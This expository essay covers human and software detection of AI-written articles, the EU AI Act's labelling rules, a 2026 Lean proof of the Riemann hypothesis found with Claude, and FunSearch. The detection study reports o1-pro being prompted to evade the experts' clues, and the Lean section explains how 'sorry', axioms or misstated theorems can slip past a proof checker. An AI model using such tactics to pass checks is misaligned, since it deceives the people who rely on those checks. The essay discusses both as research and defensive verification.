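People can also learn to recognise machine writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) used 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines, along with a counterpart to each that a language model wrote from its title and subtitle. Readers judged the articles in batches of 60, half human-written. They explained each decision but never found out whether they had been right.

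Four readers who did not use language models for writing did no better than chance on the first batch. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, although they rated their confidence 4 out of 5 on average. Five readers who often used the models for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%.

These five experts then judged four more batches, which were meant to be harder. In one, the model paraphrased its own articles. In the last, it was given a guide to the clues the experts had been using and told to avoid them. The table shows the share of AI articles caught by a majority vote of the experts and by three software detectors.

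| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93% | 60% | 73% | 7% |

The experts' majority vote misclassified one article in 300 and never flagged a human-written article as AI-generated. Pangram, in the setting shown, flagged 2.7% of the human-written articles. At that rate, a teacher checking 100 essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly suspect two or three students.

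Voting hid large differences between the experts. One of them caught only 17% of the o1-pro articles, and none in the last batch, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing test made a similar mistake about GPT-4.5. The other experts relied on different clues. One noticed the names of people in the articles. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

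Frequent chatbot use made no consistent difference in the Turing test. The experts here had longer texts to judge and used the models specifically for writing, which may explain why they did so much better. But there were only five of them, and Russell and colleagues recruited four because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done almost perfectly. The articles were all English non-fiction, and the models all date from 2024. Clues such as the frequent use of particular names can disappear with the next model, and they don't help identify AI-generated photographs.

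### The European rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires many providers to mark their output. It gives separate duties to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems.

Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with routine editing, such as correcting spelling. The Polish news report *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (Geekweek) adds that the European Commission also exempts source code and communication solely between computer systems.

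Article 50 requires deployers to tell people about AI content in two cases. The first is a deepfake, which is material that resembles a real person, object, place or event and would look authentic. If the work is evidently artistic or satirical, deployers can disclose this in a way that does not spoil it. The second is AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* notes that ordinary marketing copy usually falls outside the rule on text, so Article 50 does not require a visible label on all AI output.

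These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty for systems already on the market before 2 August. Weil's *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026) had mentioned a proposal in January to delay that duty until February 2027. The December deadline has now passed, so the duty covers both old and new systems. Content already in circulation before 2 August does not need a mark. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

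A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June, explains how to comply. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice*, no single marking technique is sufficient under the code. Signatories must use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, and providers must offer a way to detect their marks. The Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July, but signing it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the law.

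A mark that satisfies the law may still be useless to the person looking at the content. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. Anyone can check a file for Claude's credentials with a free tool. But Anthropic currently limits its text detector to certain organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies that must check their own output, so most readers cannot tell watermarked text from other text.

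### What a label leaves out

If ChatGPT's claim that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in 1815 had carried a perfectly reliable label, a reader would have known that a machine wrote the sentence, but not that the date was wrong or why the model produced it. An accurate essay that a person wrote and Claude translated could carry the same watermark as an essay that Claude made up. A label can make only an artefact's provenance transparent, and only partly, because it usually doesn't record what the user asked for or which parts a person changed. A journal that asks researchers to declare their use of AI has the same problem unless it also asks what the AI did.

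Labels do not provide some of what many people want from AI. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. All three groups most often prioritised accuracy and privacy when using AI. Policy specialists were more likely than the others to prioritise knowing that an output was AI-generated. In an everyday scenario, 72% of users put sources among the three most useful kinds of information. Users also wanted to know how confident the system was, but few said their tools showed this.

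Smith and colleagues therefore criticise policies that treat transparency as a matter of disclosure labels. Sources and confidence scores also have problems. For example, ChatGPT gave an invented article by "B. Hutchinson" as a source, which misled people until somebody looked for it.

### Why readers care about origin

There is still a good case for labels, because what readers take a text to be depends on where they think it came from. Bajohr (2024), in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, describes a "standard expectation" that a human wrote an unfamiliar text and wanted to say something with it. Readers seldom notice this assumption until it turns out to be false.

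His best example is from 1960, when the computer scientist Theo Lutz published a computer-generated Christmas poem in a youth magazine under the name "electronus". Some readers wrote in to complain about modern poets, and one said that there seemed to be something behind the poem. Only one reader recognised it as a computer's work. People also make the opposite mistake. Around 2011, the Twitter account @horse_ebooks won admirers because its posts looked like the accidental wit of a broken advertising program. Many lost their enthusiasm when they learned that artists had written the posts.

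Labels matter more when a reader relies on the writer's sincerity. Bajohr draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who make a statement implicitly claim to mean it. A love letter matters to its recipient because somebody feels what it expresses. The same words from a language model would not be evidence of anyone's feelings. A label can show the recipient whether a person or a model wrote the letter, which they could not work out by checking whether its sentences are true.

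The European exception for reviewed text fits this argument. A newspaper that checks an AI-written report and takes responsibility for its contents can publish it without a visible label, even though readers may not know that a machine wrote it.

Bajohr doubts that labels will preserve the standard expectation. He argues that once people know a machine could have written a text, no certificate or law can completely remove their doubt, because people can always get around technical checks. He also thinks readers cannot live with this doubt permanently, and speculates that they will eventually read most texts as "post-artificial", paying attention to what a text says and not to who wrote it. Weather forecasts are already nearly there, and he expects blog posts and even newspaper articles to follow. Literature would change more slowly, especially memoirs and personal essays, which depend on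 having a human author.

However, a label can be useful without removing all doubt. A valid credential from a camera gives a photo editor more reason to trust a picture of a flood, even though the scene could still have been staged. Bajohr's prediction is most plausible for texts like the weather forecast, which a reader can judge by whether it rains. A reader of a memoir usually has no such test and has to rely on the author.

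## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof should be one of the easier kinds of text to accept from a machine, because readers can check each step instead of trusting the author, as they must with a memoir. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Many mathematicians had considered the hypothesis the most important unsolved problem in their field. Within a day other people's software had checked every step, although nobody, including Alpöge, understood the whole argument.

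### What the hypothesis says

Primes are the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are 25 of them up to 100 and 78,498 up to a million, so their share falls from 25% to about 7.8%. A smooth formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any point x. At a million it gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this error grows at most slightly faster than the square root of x, and at a million it cannot exceed about 550.

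Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the sum is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler had shown that the sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, which is why the function contains information about primes. The sum is finite only when s is greater than 1, but the function extends smoothly in exactly one way to every complex number other than 1. Complex numbers fill a plane as ordinary numbers fill a line, and the real part of a complex number is its horizontal position.

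The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many others, including one near 1/2 + 14.13i. The hypothesis is that every non-trivial zero has real part 1/2, meaning they all lie on one vertical line. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions an online database of more than 103 billion non-trivial zeros, all on the line.

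Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime estimate, and the real part of the zero determines how fast the wave grows. Between a million and a trillion, a wave from a zero on the line grows about 1,000-fold, while a wave from a zero with real part 0.9 would grow about 250,000-fold. Finding a single zero like that would refute the hypothesis, but checking zeros one by one could never prove it.

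### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge wrote no paper. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which an author states a theorem and then gives the proof in enough detail for a program to check every inference. Here is a complete Lean proof, much like one that Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, uses to introduce the language in his slides (de Moura (2025) also starts with odd numbers):

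```
theorem seven_is_odd : ∃ k : Nat, 7 = 2 * k + 1 :=
  ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line is the statement. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and Nat stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the line means that 7 = 2k + 1 for some such number k, which is the definition of 7 being odd. The second line is the proof. It gives 3 as the value of k, and "rfl", short for reflexivity, is the claim that the two sides are then equal. Lean calculates 2 × 3 + 1, gets 7 and accepts the proof. If the proof gave 4 instead, the right-hand side would be 9 and Lean would reject it.

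A small part of Lean called the kernel checks whether a proof is valid by applying a fixed set of logical rules. Nothing else has to be reliable, so a language model can try thousands of bad arguments and the kernel will reject them all. The kernel could have a bug, but people have written versions of it in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

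The kernel cannot tell whether a statement means what its author intended. Suppose somebody who wanted to define odd numbers left out the 2:

```
theorem eight_is_odd : ∃ k : Nat, 8 = k + 1 :=
  ⟨7, rfl⟩
```

Lean accepts this, because 7 + 1 is 8. The proof is valid, but it shows only that 8 comes after another number. Lean doesn't check the theorem's name, so a person has to read the first line to notice the mistake.

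An author can also leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, which makes Lean treat the statement as proved for the time being. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the Riemann hypothesis had a Lean statement with "sorry" as its proof, and people could still formalise results that depended on it. Alternatively, an author can add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Both are easy to find because Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem.

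Lean users had been worrying about deliberate cheating. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one user recalled in December 2025 that when somebody proposed a system for certifying Lean proofs, others immediately found ways to fool it. Another wanted people to test Comparator, a tool that checks whether a file proves the intended theorem, before they really needed it, which they did less than a year later.

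### Six weeks with Claude

Alpöge announced the proof in "remark.pdf", a four-page note on his website. He and Claude had started in earnest on 6 October, and the main breakthrough came on 15 November. By the next day they could also prove a generalised version of the hypothesis. The Lean proof had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

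Alpöge chose the approach. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov had to prove an upper limit on the number of solutions to certain equations. He did this by constructing a low-degree polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. For example, (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ has degree 6 and is zero three times over at both 1 and 2. A polynomial of degree 6 can be zero at most six times, counting repeats, so if it is zero three times over at every solution, there are at most two solutions.

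Stepanov used derivatives, a tool from calculus, to count how many times over his polynomial was zero. Whole numbers have no derivatives in this sense, so Alpöge instead used a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

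Alpöge wrote that, near the end, Claude "far outpaced me". In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". He promised to learn the argument and write it up properly. His note is the main public record of how he and Claude found the proof, and it relies on a machine's account for some of the mathematics, but the Lean check does not depend on that account.

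Alpöge also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too bad to post. Many news reports repeated the number as fact. He later said the number was a joke and that he found absurdly large numbers funny, according to HeadTopics' copy of a WIRED Japan report, *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

### What the checkers checked

James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof on the day it appeared. But he warned that people had to make sure Lean was proving what they wanted it to, according to the New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

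The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that the theorem was correctly stated and its proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's library of definitions and theorems.) unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it. The definition says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros, then the real part of s is 1/2. (It excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, even at 1, where the zeta function has none.) A mathematician can read this definition in a minute. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal statement more than a year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so Alpöge and Claude did not choose the wording of the theorem they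 had to prove.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error. The five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. Sutherland then ran other checkers. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third, lean4lean, reached a limit on computing steps in five files and accepted them once he raised the limit. He also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a good way to catch a misstatement.

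Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers worked on an inert export, a copy of the proof that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

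The certified theorems include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Mathematicians expect the same to hold for still wider families of functions, which the theorems do not cover. On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to some of these families. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains that the extension's code also compiles but takes three results from the published literature as axioms. Somebody still has to compare those axioms with the published theorems, a step Alpöge's proof does not need because it adds no axioms of its own.

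The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and software cannot provide that acceptance.

### From 17 million lines to six pages

Alpöge conceded within days that his code was "full of garbage", although it compiled. Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, soon rewrote it. On 25 November they released two versions of the proof in Lean, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. (Published line counts vary, partly because some include comments.) The rewrite kept the five main theorems and passed independent checks. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes the compact version as the product of "golfing",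 a programmers' game of writing code as briefly as possible. The more readable version is about four times as long, so line count is a poor guide to how easily a person can follow a proof.

Rubinstein's guides were more useful for understanding the idea. He had released a draft by 22 November, and his analysis sets out the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, one of the argument's central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties can conflict with each other. For example, a whole number that is a multiple of 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. In the proof, a conflict of this kind leads to estimates with the exponent 1/2, the same exponent as in the hypothesis. Divisibility seems to play the part here that repeated zeros played for Stepanov.

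Others tried to write out the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. The rh-lean-roadmap project published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki published 1,155. This was quick progress, since Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had told WIRED that mathematicians working together could get the proof below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000. These versions were readable, but AI did much of the writing, and no independent person had reviewed either in full. An exposition can misdescribe a step and still read well. The Lean proof was very hard to read, but it had been fully checked, and a mistake in the code would have stopped it from compiling.

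The shortest account, a six-page note by the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz, came on 2 December. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* draws on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the note's main result, the fourth-power criterion. Holtz builds a weighted sum over selected primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The value at j⁴ gets a weight of 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so a few samples can stand in for all the numbers between them. At j = 10, the weight is 4,000 and the actual distance is 4,641.

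Holtz proves that if the resulting total stays below a certain limit as it grows, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A zero off the critical line would produce waves whose peaks exceed that limit, and these peaks would still appear if only fourth powers were considered. The proof uses only results known before 20 November.

Holtz does not prove that the total stays below the limit. This inequality is the hardest part of the arithmetic, and she openly leaves it to the Lean proof, which uses the theta lifts. Someone who works through the six-page note can explain why the inequality is enough, but still has to rely on a computer for the inequality itself. Holtz had help from ChatGPT in writing the note, but this does not affect its value, since a trained reader can check six pages.

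| Version | Released | Length | What it gives a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude | 20 November | 17.4 million lines | Full proof in Lean |
| Sernau and colleagues, compact | 25 November | about 76,000 lines | Full proof in Lean |
| Sernau and colleagues, readable | 25 November | about 300,000 lines | Full proof in Lean |
| rh-lean-roadmap | late November | 1,687 pages | Exposition without a full independent review |
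| Naskręcki | late November | 1,155 pages | Exposition without a full independent review |
| Rubinstein | draft by 22 November | 15 steps | Outline of the main argument |
| Holtz | 2 December | 6 pages | Proof that an inequality is enough |

### The dispute over understanding

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had helped to verify the proof, said in the Hindustan Times, "We just don't know what the proof is." Few mathematicians disputed that in November, but they disagreed about how much such a proof was worth and whether Alpöge should have released it.

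Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University was the harshest critic of the proof's value. He told Quanta, in a remark quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, that mathematics, like the rest of science, is about asking "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". Maynard said that almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so mathematicians mainly wanted to know why it was true. He also thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it properly.

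A bare proof provides more than Radziwiłł's remark suggests. Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form. The conclusions of those that assume only what Alpöge proved now hold unconditionally, and mathematicians can use them without understanding theta lifts.

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on a rival proof for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo's draft, which Understanding AI puts at 900 pages, came out the same day as Alpöge's proof. Conrad found it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was in no state to circulate. Masullo had not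 finished writing up his argument, but he understood it better than Alpöge understood his finished proof.

Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, although he tells his students that understanding is the goal. He wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", according to another article in the Hindustan Times. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. He borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's account, Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, and had not claimed to have written it in the usual way.

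The next twelve days went largely as Calegari expected. Rubinstein and Holtz could explain the argument because it was correct, and neither had to wait for Alpöge. They also did work that Granville thought the author should have done, and Conrad's complaint still applies to that work.

Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect solving them to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. After the announcement, he said that the proof would take time to digest and that there was at least a human author to consult. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* also quotes him comparing AI's work to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren, though he may have been speaking of AI mathematics in general. The newspaper pairs this with William Thurston's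 1994 statement that the measure of mathematicians' success was whether they enabled people "to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics."

It is still unclear whether the proof contains the kind of idea Tao hoped for. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from earlier work, and Rubinstein's guide links the primes to elliptic curves in a way that surprised people. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was new theory and how much existing technique. Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof.

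Mathematicians had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, and Buzzard was leading a project to write it in Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude finished the project in eleven days, with some fourteen million lines of code. The Lean proof is nearly as long as Alpöge's, but nobody complained that it left the theorem unexplained, because people already had the explanation.

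### Must a proof be surveyable?

Philosophers had this argument over the four-colour theorem after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a computer-assisted proof in 1976. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof in the traditional sense must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. No one could do this for the computer's part. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem, but he thought that accepting it changed what "proof" meant, because mathematicians now relied partly on evidence that a machine was reliable, much as a physicist relies on an instrument.

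Tymoczko illustrated this with an imaginary Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon proves so many brilliant theorems that his colleagues come to trust him completely. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone to check, and other mathematicians write "Simon says" where a proof should be. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" had the same form, even though there might be better reasons to trust the computer.

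If Claude had only announced that the Riemann hypothesis was true, mathematicians would have been in the position of Simon's colleagues. Duede and Davey's paper on computational opacity gives a reason to think Lean changes this. They accept that people can learn the four-colour theorem from Appel and Haken's program. They argue that people can also gain a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on observation or experiment) from a neural network's proofs, if those proofs go through a checker that automates the way humans check proofs. This holds even if the network is completely opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

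On this view, whether the theorem is true doesn't depend on how Claude works or how long the proof is. A person can read the kernel's code and understand each of its rules. In Creel's terms, the checker can be functionally transparent to a reader who can't follow its run through 17 million lines.

Someone on Tymoczko's side can correctly reply that the result still depends on a physical computer, which could fail. But a person who checks a long proof by hand depends on memory and notes, which fail more often, and mathematicians don't usually conclude that long handwritten proofs are experiments. Agreement between separately written kernels on different machines makes an undetected failure very unlikely. Duede and Davey seem to have the stronger argument about whether mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true.

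For most of history, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so they learned both that the theorem was true and why. Tymoczko's demand that proofs be surveyable, meaning that a person can read and check them in full, therefore protected understanding as well as certainty. The proof checker Lean can replace surveyability only as a source of certainty, because it doesn't show people why the theorem is true.

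The four-colour proof also left people with more understanding than Alpöge's did at first. Appel and Haken devised the strategy and knew why checking the cases would prove the theorem, while the computer did the repetitive part. In the Riemann proof, Claude also supplied some of the strategy, which other people had to recover from the code. The four-colour proof got shorter as well, but much more slowly. About twenty years later, Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut its 1,834 cases to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq to check the whole argument.

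Philosophers have long disagreed about how formal proofs relate to ordinary ones. One position, which *Epistemic Value of Proof* calls the Standard View, is that an ordinary proof is roughly an abbreviation of a formal one. Critics reply that formal proofs consist purely of symbols and rules, while ordinary proofs also convey knowledge of their subject. The Riemann case supports the critics, because mathematicians had the full, unabbreviated formal proof from the first day and still had to work out what it was about.

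### OpenAI's earlier proof, and authors on video

On 6 October, the day Alpöge and Claude started in earnest, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement in which the zeros stay some fixed distance away from the vertical line with real part 1. One version of OpenAI's result rules out zeros with real part above 11/12, and another lowers that bound to 7/8. Because the non-trivial zeros are symmetrical about the line with real part 1/2, the second version confines them to the strip between 1/8 and 7/8, whereas the full hypothesis places them all on the line at 1/2.

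OpenAI released its proof with a 199-page AI-generated explanation. Researchers have been frustrated with AI's explanations of its own arguments, but this one was easier for them to read than Lean code. Keating found that the proof used many ideas that people "had toyed with" but never put together. Simplifications and improvements followed, as they did for Alpöge's proof. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists a direct Lean proof by Alex Kontorovich and two formalisations of results that refine the 7/8 version.

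Some institutions have started to ask for evidence that authors understand what they submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but one author of each paper must explain the work in a video. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

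Alpöge could have explained why he chose his approach in such a video in November, but he says he would have struggled with the parts that Claude worked out. The rule gives authors a reason to learn an argument before they submit it. A fluent explanation is weak evidence that the argument is correct, so reviewers would still need to check the proof or have a program like Lean check it.

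## FunSearch's programs and AlphaZero's chess ideas

Mathematicians knew that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct before anyone understood it, and then had to extract the idea from the code. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried two ways of making that step easier. FunSearch, a system from 2023, looks for short computer programs, so people can read its discoveries. The other attempt searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a chess program that gives no reasons for its moves, for ideas that grandmasters could learn.

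### Cap sets

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In two dimensions, the points are the nine pairs (a, b) whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their first coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 and their second coordinates do too. For example, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line. So do (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), although that line wraps around from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest.

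A simple way to build a cap set is to go through the points in some order, adding each one unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. Here is the procedure in numerical order:

| Point | Added? | Line it would complete |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | |
| (0,1) | yes | |
| (0,2) | no | with (0,0) and (0,1) |
| (1,0) | yes | |
| (1,1) | yes | |
| (1,2) | no | with (1,0) and (1,1) |
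| (2,0) | no | with (0,0) and (1,0) |
| (2,1) | no | with (0,1) and (1,1) |
| (2,2) | no | with (0,0) and (1,1) |

This gives four points, the most possible in two dimensions. The procedure works in any number of dimensions, but numerical order soon becomes a bad choice because it always selects exactly the points that contain no 2. In three dimensions, it selects 8 points when 9 are possible. In eight dimensions, it selects 256 of the 6,561 points, and mathematicians already had a cap set of 496. Nobody knows the largest possible size beyond six dimensions.

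### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, wrote this procedure as a fixed program with one replaceable function, called "priority". This function scores every point, and the program considers the points from the highest score to the lowest. The starting version gave every point the same score, and FunSearch's task was to find a better version.

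FunSearch works in a loop. The software takes two earlier priority functions from a database, favouring those that produced large cap sets and, among functions with equal results, shorter ones. It copies them into a prompt as "priority_v0" and "priority_v1", with the better one second, and adds the opening line of an empty "priority_v2". The language model Codey fills in the rest. Another program, the evaluator, runs the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set. If the function crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, the software discards it. Otherwise the function goes into the database and may appear in a later prompt.

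The database keeps separate populations of functions so that one mediocre idea can't take over the search. Every four hours, the software deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a good function in a surviving population. The published results took about a million samples from the model.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded, but that doesn't affect whether the set is valid. For any two points, exactly one third point completes a line, so a computer can verify the set by going through its 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third point is never in the set. This is almost instant and requires no information about where the set came from.

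### Reading the winning code

The researchers learned more from the program than they could have from a list of the set's 512 points, which would have established the record without explaining the set's structure. They noticed that the program's score for a point depended on whether the same number appeared at matching positions from the front and the back, such as second and second from last. They simplified the code by hand into an explicit description of the set, and saw that the set resembled the Hill cap, a known cap set of 112 points in six dimensions.

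The researchers learned more from a second program, about how fast cap sets grow. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has cₙ points, mathematicians want to know how large the nth root of cₙ can get. The 512-point set gives about 2.18. Other constructions do better by using an admissible set, a collection of rows of 0s, 1s and 2s, to combine small cap sets into huge ones. The best lower bound from this approach had been 2.2180, and FunSearch raised it to 2.2184 with an admissible set of 792 rows, each 12 entries long.

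The code for this set handled the 12 positions in four groups of three, such as positions 0, 4 and 8. The researchers suspected a symmetry, checked for it, and found that rotating the three entries within any group of a row in the set gives another row in the set. Each of the four groups has three rotations, so a row and its rotations, up to 81 rows in total, are either all in the set or all outside it.

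The researchers had not asked for this symmetry. Once they knew about it, they told FunSearch to consider only symmetric sets, which left far fewer choices to make and allowed much larger searches. FunSearch then found a set of 237,984 rows of 24 entries, which gave a bound of 2.2202. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as the largest improvement in 20 years, and includes a remark about FunSearch's solutions: "When I study them, I learn something." *X-evolve* (2025), a later system that also searched among symmetric sets, has since raised the bound slightly, to 2.2203, which is still far below the best upper limit, 2.756.

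The program alone added 0.0004 to the bound, and the symmetry added another 0.0018, so most of the improvement came after people had read the code.

FunSearch also produced a readable rule for bin packing, the problem of fitting items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives and two bins have 33 and 70 units free. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 3 that may never be filled. FunSearch's rules generally put an item in a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, so they would probably put this one in the second. In one set of tests with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than the theoretical minimum and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more.

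Programs like these are transparent in that a reader can follow how they build a cap set or choose a bin, but Codey, the model that generated them, is still opaque. Its parameters don't show why it wrote one line and not another, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that it made little use of the problem's context and served mainly as a source of varied, working code. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) likewise treats the method as a general-purpose search through candidates, and cautions against crediting the model with "understanding" cap sets. Repeating the experiment with newer models would not settle this, because, as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) points out, their training data may include the record-breaking program.

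### AlphaEvolve's longer programs

FunSearch's programs were readable partly because they were short. FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025), can change a whole file of several hundred lines in any programming language, and its evaluator can spend hours testing each version.

Some of AlphaEvolve's programs are still easy to follow. One rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind lists readable code among the rule's practical advantages, because engineers can predict what it will do and fix it if it goes wrong. In mathematics, *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) identifies standard methods in AlphaEvolve's code, such as network flow, which earlier work had already applied to the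 problem.

Readability also depends on what people ask AlphaEvolve to write. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using it in two ways on 67 mathematical problems. In "search mode", AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for a good object within a time limit, each starting from the best object found so far. The final result may come from a chain of specialised programs, which the researchers say are hard to interpret. The object itself can still be studied, and in one case it led to a new paper by Terence Tao.

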